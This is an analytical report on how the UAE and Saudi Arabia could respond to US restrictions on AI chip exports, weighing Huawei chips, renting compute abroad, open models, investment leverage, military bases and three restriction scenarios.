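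The UAE would have more to lose by buying Huawei chips. G42 has already paid to remove Huawei equipment, and American companies are the main expected users of its largest site. Installing Huawei chips there would put those customers and the UAE's status under US export rules at risk. The Saudi company Humain has also promised not to buy from Huawei, but other Saudi companies could do so without directly breaking that promise.

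### Computing power abroad

Since 30 November, Huawei has rented out clusters of Ascend 950 chips to customers outside China, according to TechNode's *Huawei Cloud brings Ascend 950 AI computing service to overseas markets* (2026). IT Reseller's *Huawei soll seine KI-Cluster nun weltweit vermieten* attributes demand for the service partly to geopolitics and partly to customers who want more than one supplier. A Gulf company could rent the chips without importing them, but the service depends on the same limited chip production. The American warning about Huawei chips covers their use, so renting them could also be legally risky.

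Renting American chips in other countries is a better substitute. Arab News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026) describes the November rule on remote access as aimed at China, and the rule does not restrict Emirati or Saudi customers. G42 or Humain could therefore rent Nvidia chips in Virginia or Frankfurt if Washington stopped shipments to the Gulf. BIS could later write a similar rule for Gulf companies, but it would need a reason to treat them like Chinese companies.

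Core42 already has computing power in the United States. It is expanding its Lake Mariner site in New York from 18 to 60 MW and signed a lease for 20 MW in Minneapolis in May, EnterpriseAM reports. The two sites together could run about 24,000 to 35,000 chips at the rates of power per chip in Humain's October order, up to a third of the number in Stargate UAE's first phase. Core42 needs no export licence to install chips there, because the chips stay in the country. Most European countries are also outside the licence requirement.

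Owning data centres abroad gives a Gulf state computing power, but less control over it than it would have at home. American authorities could seize a data centre in New York or restrict what it does, and any future US law on frontier AI could apply there. This arrangement would suit an American government worried about unregulated training in Abu Dhabi.

Gulf governments may also hesitate to send sensitive data abroad. They could use a "digital embassy", a data centre that stays under the laws of the state whose data it holds. Estonia keeps copies of important government databases at such a site in Luxembourg, which Luxembourg's officials cannot enter without Estonian permission. No Gulf state has one yet. The consultant Jesse Marks told EnterpriseAM that accepting sensitive work it cannot see is a lot to ask of a host country.

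### Open models and other chip designers

Under a chip restriction, people in the Gulf could still download open-weight models, whose weights the developer has published. NDTV reports that the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Moonshot have narrowed the gap with the best American models, often at a fraction of the cost. The Week's *How the Gulf has emerged the newest battleground in global AI race* (2026) argues that a US strategy centred on chips may struggle to counter such models.

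Open models would also give Abu Dhabi the control over weights that Faisal Al Bannai wants. However, serving a model to millions of people takes many chips, and downloaded weights would not replace chips that G42 could not import. Open models would mainly help the Gulf states get more use out of the chips they already had.

Buying from another American designer would not get around a restriction, because AMD and Qualcomm chips need the same US approvals as Nvidia's. EnterpriseAM also finds that no rival yet matches Nvidia's Blackwell for training. A European or Korean designer would probably not help either if it used TSMC's factories, since the foreign direct product rule can cover chips made there.

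### Shares in American AI companies

The Abu Dhabi fund MGX has invested in three of the leading American AI developers, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, and co-led a $30 billion funding round for Anthropic in February 2026. Qatar's sovereign wealth fund, the Qatar Investment Authority, has also invested in Anthropic, as have companies linked to two other Abu Dhabi investors.

These shares give the Gulf states access to executives, but probably little power over export policy. Anthropic's October filing to sell shares to the public names no Gulf investor, because none owns the 5% that requires disclosure. Existing investors expect a valuation of $1.5 to $1.75 trillion, so a holding just below 5% would still be worth about $75 billion or more. A fund that sold its shares in protest would be selling them to another investor, perhaps at a loss, and would not take any money back from Anthropic.

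The threat to withhold new money is stronger. AI companies need enormous sums for computing power, and a fund that can commit billions quickly is useful to them, though less so once they can raise money on the stock market.

### Investment pledges

The UAE has promised to invest $1.4 trillion in the United States over ten years, which would average $140 billion a year. It is often unclear whether such figures refer to money promised or already spent. The July 2026 rule in the Federal Register describes the UAE as a source of direct investment "valued at over $1 trillion", while Semafor's *UAE wins access to US AI chips and other advanced technology* says the UAE has pledged more than $1 trillion. Neither says how much of the $1.4 trillion the UAE has spent.

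If access were cut, the UAE could withhold only the part of its promised US investment that it has not yet spent. Factories and data centres that Emirati funds have already paid for would stay in the United States. The unspent part gives the UAE leverage, but if the UAE invests slowly, American officials have less reason to believe it will deliver the rest.

Saudi Arabia is less able to threaten to withhold investment. Its crown prince promised almost $1 trillion in November 2025, but the kingdom also has expensive projects at home, and Humain is borrowing from a state fund to pay for its first chips. Qatar's $1.2 trillion economic partnership is also a target, not money already invested.

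### Energy, bases and the war with Iran

Cutting oil exports would be a poor way for a Gulf state to respond in a dispute over chips, because it would lose income immediately and raise prices for every importer, including friendly ones. Electricity gives the Gulf more practical leverage, because American AI companies want sites with power, and the Gulf can offer it along with land and money to build. Mohammed Soliman of the Middle East Institute told EnterpriseAM that the Gulf is deliberately making itself part of America's global computing network, to serve regions that data centres in the United States cannot easily reach.

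The UAE's strongest source of leverage has been its military support for the United States. It fought Iran alongside US forces and helped keep oil moving through the Strait of Hormuz, according to Hindustan Times. In July, the United States rewarded it with an export status that neither Israel nor Saudi Arabia has.

The US military also uses bases in the Gulf, including Al Dhafra in the UAE and Al Udeid in Qatar. A host government could limit flights or delay a renewal of base rights without closing a base. Such a threat would worry the Pentagon more than the loss of a chip order. But the Gulf states rely on American forces and weapons for protection from Iran, which attacked them this year. They probably would not risk their defence to get computing power if the restriction were temporary.

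### What the Gulf states would lose

Humain has many projects that depend on American chips. EnterpriseAM's *Humain's buildout picks up an Egyptian-Indian crew* (2026) lists several besides the 500 MW site it plans with xAI:

- a $5 billion "AI Zone" with Amazon Web Services;
- a programme with the Saudi company Center3 that starts at up to 250 MW and could grow to 1 GW;
- a separate agreement for 250 MW, worth 8.8 billion riyals (about $2.3 billion), with the Saudi company Al Moammar Information Systems.

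A chip cut-off would waste only part of the value of these projects, because chips are a large part of the cost and Humain would not normally pay for chips it never received. At $40,000 each, the 100,000 chips for Stargate UAE's first phase cost about $4 billion. The Gulf companies would be left with buildings, substations and power plants that earned nothing, and with loans they had expected to repay with customers' payments.

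They could also lose customers. An American company that had reserved 50 MW from Humain could move to another country if the chips did not arrive, and might not return when the restriction ended. A wider dispute could also put American cloud services at risk. Microsoft planned to open a group of Saudi data centres in November, which would let government bodies run AI applications inside the kingdom, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Microsoft to Make Its Saudi Arabia Datacenter Region Available in November* (2026).

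Chips already installed would keep working, at least at first. But some fail every year, and replacement chips also need US authorisation. If the restriction covered spare parts, a cluster would slowly shrink. The US government could make this worse by limiting software updates or repairs by American engineers. It might hesitate to do so at Stargate UAE, because that would also hurt OpenAI.

### Three possible restrictions

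The cheapest response depends on what Washington restricts and for how long.

| Restriction | Cheapest response for the UAE | Cheapest response for Saudi Arabia |
|---|---|---|
| A pause in new licences | Buy through G42 and Core42, which need no licence | Wait, and rent abroad if the pause lasts |
| A permanent cap | Put further growth in the United States and Europe | Accept it at first and negotiate a higher limit |
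| Loss of approved status | Apply for licences and let American companies import chips | No such status to lose; if Humain's licence is revoked, meet US demands to restore it |

A pause in new licences would barely affect the UAE if its exemption stayed in place. G42, Core42 and eight American companies could keep importing, and only unlisted buyers such as MGX would have to wait. Humain would be more exposed. It expects about 6,000 chips by the end of 2026 and another 21,000 from mid-2027, so a pause that ended in spring might cause little disruption, while one that lasted all year would delay most of the order. Some of its buildings will not be ready before then anyway. Contractors have 16 months to finish the first 16 MW at a new site in Riyadh, which puts completion in early 2028.

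Huawei would be a poor substitute if American chip shipments paused briefly. It asked for 12 months to build data centres in Egypt with only 2,008 chips, so American shipments could resume before a Chinese replacement was running.

If the United States permanently limited each country to 100,000 Blackwell Ultras, the UAE would reach the limit with the first phase of Stargate UAE. It could afford to build its next clusters abroad, and Core42 already knows how to run them there. But Abu Dhabi would have to give up most of the planned 5 GW campus or, if the cap counted chips rather than computing power, wait for newer chips.

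Saudi Arabia would feel the same cap later, because 100,000 chips is almost four times Humain's October order. The kingdom could use the first few years to bargain, and could reserve American chips for the most demanding work while running simpler services on Chinese ones as they became available. A cap that still applied in 2030 would push the Gulf towards China more than a sudden refusal would today. Chinese supply should be larger by then, and with no prospect of more American chips, the Gulf states would have less reason to avoid Huawei.

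If BIS let the exemption for G42 and Core42 lapse in April 2027, the UAE could still get chips through individual licences and through imports by OpenAI and Microsoft. Relying on these would be a much smaller loss for Abu Dhabi than giving up control of G42 to American investors.

A harsher decision, such as a presumption of denial for the whole country, would leave the UAE with fewer options. It would probably respond by holding back investment and appealing to the White House, where its help in the war counts most.

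If BIS withdrew Humain's licence, Humain could offer its buildings and power to Amazon or xAI, but American operators need licences in Saudi Arabia too, so they would have to apply. If BIS had revoked the licence over a specific problem, such as a Chinese customer, dropping that customer would be cheaper than looking for other chips.

### Who depends more on whom

Soliman sees "a genuine lock-in effect" between the Gulf and the large American cloud companies, which have planned sites and signed contracts there and want the Gulf's capital and electricity. On this view, a long cut-off would hurt companies with considerable influence in Washington, and the administration would soon look for a way to end it.

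The Gulf states have little leverage as chip buyers. Humain's order of about 27,000 chips is less than 0.5% of the number Nvidia will produce in 2026, and even Qatar's allowance of 300,000 chips through 2028 is about 5% of one year's output. Nvidia could probably sell those chips elsewhere, since computing power is scarce in the United States and Europe. Hancock describes the Gulf's AI ambitions as closely tied to Nvidia, and neither G42 nor Humain could find another supplier of similar size.

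For the next two or three years, the Gulf states therefore need American chips more than American chip companies need Gulf customers. The governments depend on each other more equally, because the United States cannot quickly replace its Gulf bases or an ally that fought beside it against Iran. Abu Dhabi can use that military relationship to get better terms, as it did in July. Riyadh has less to offer militarily, and its AI plans depend more on foreign customers and borrowed money, so losing access would probably force it to compromise sooner.
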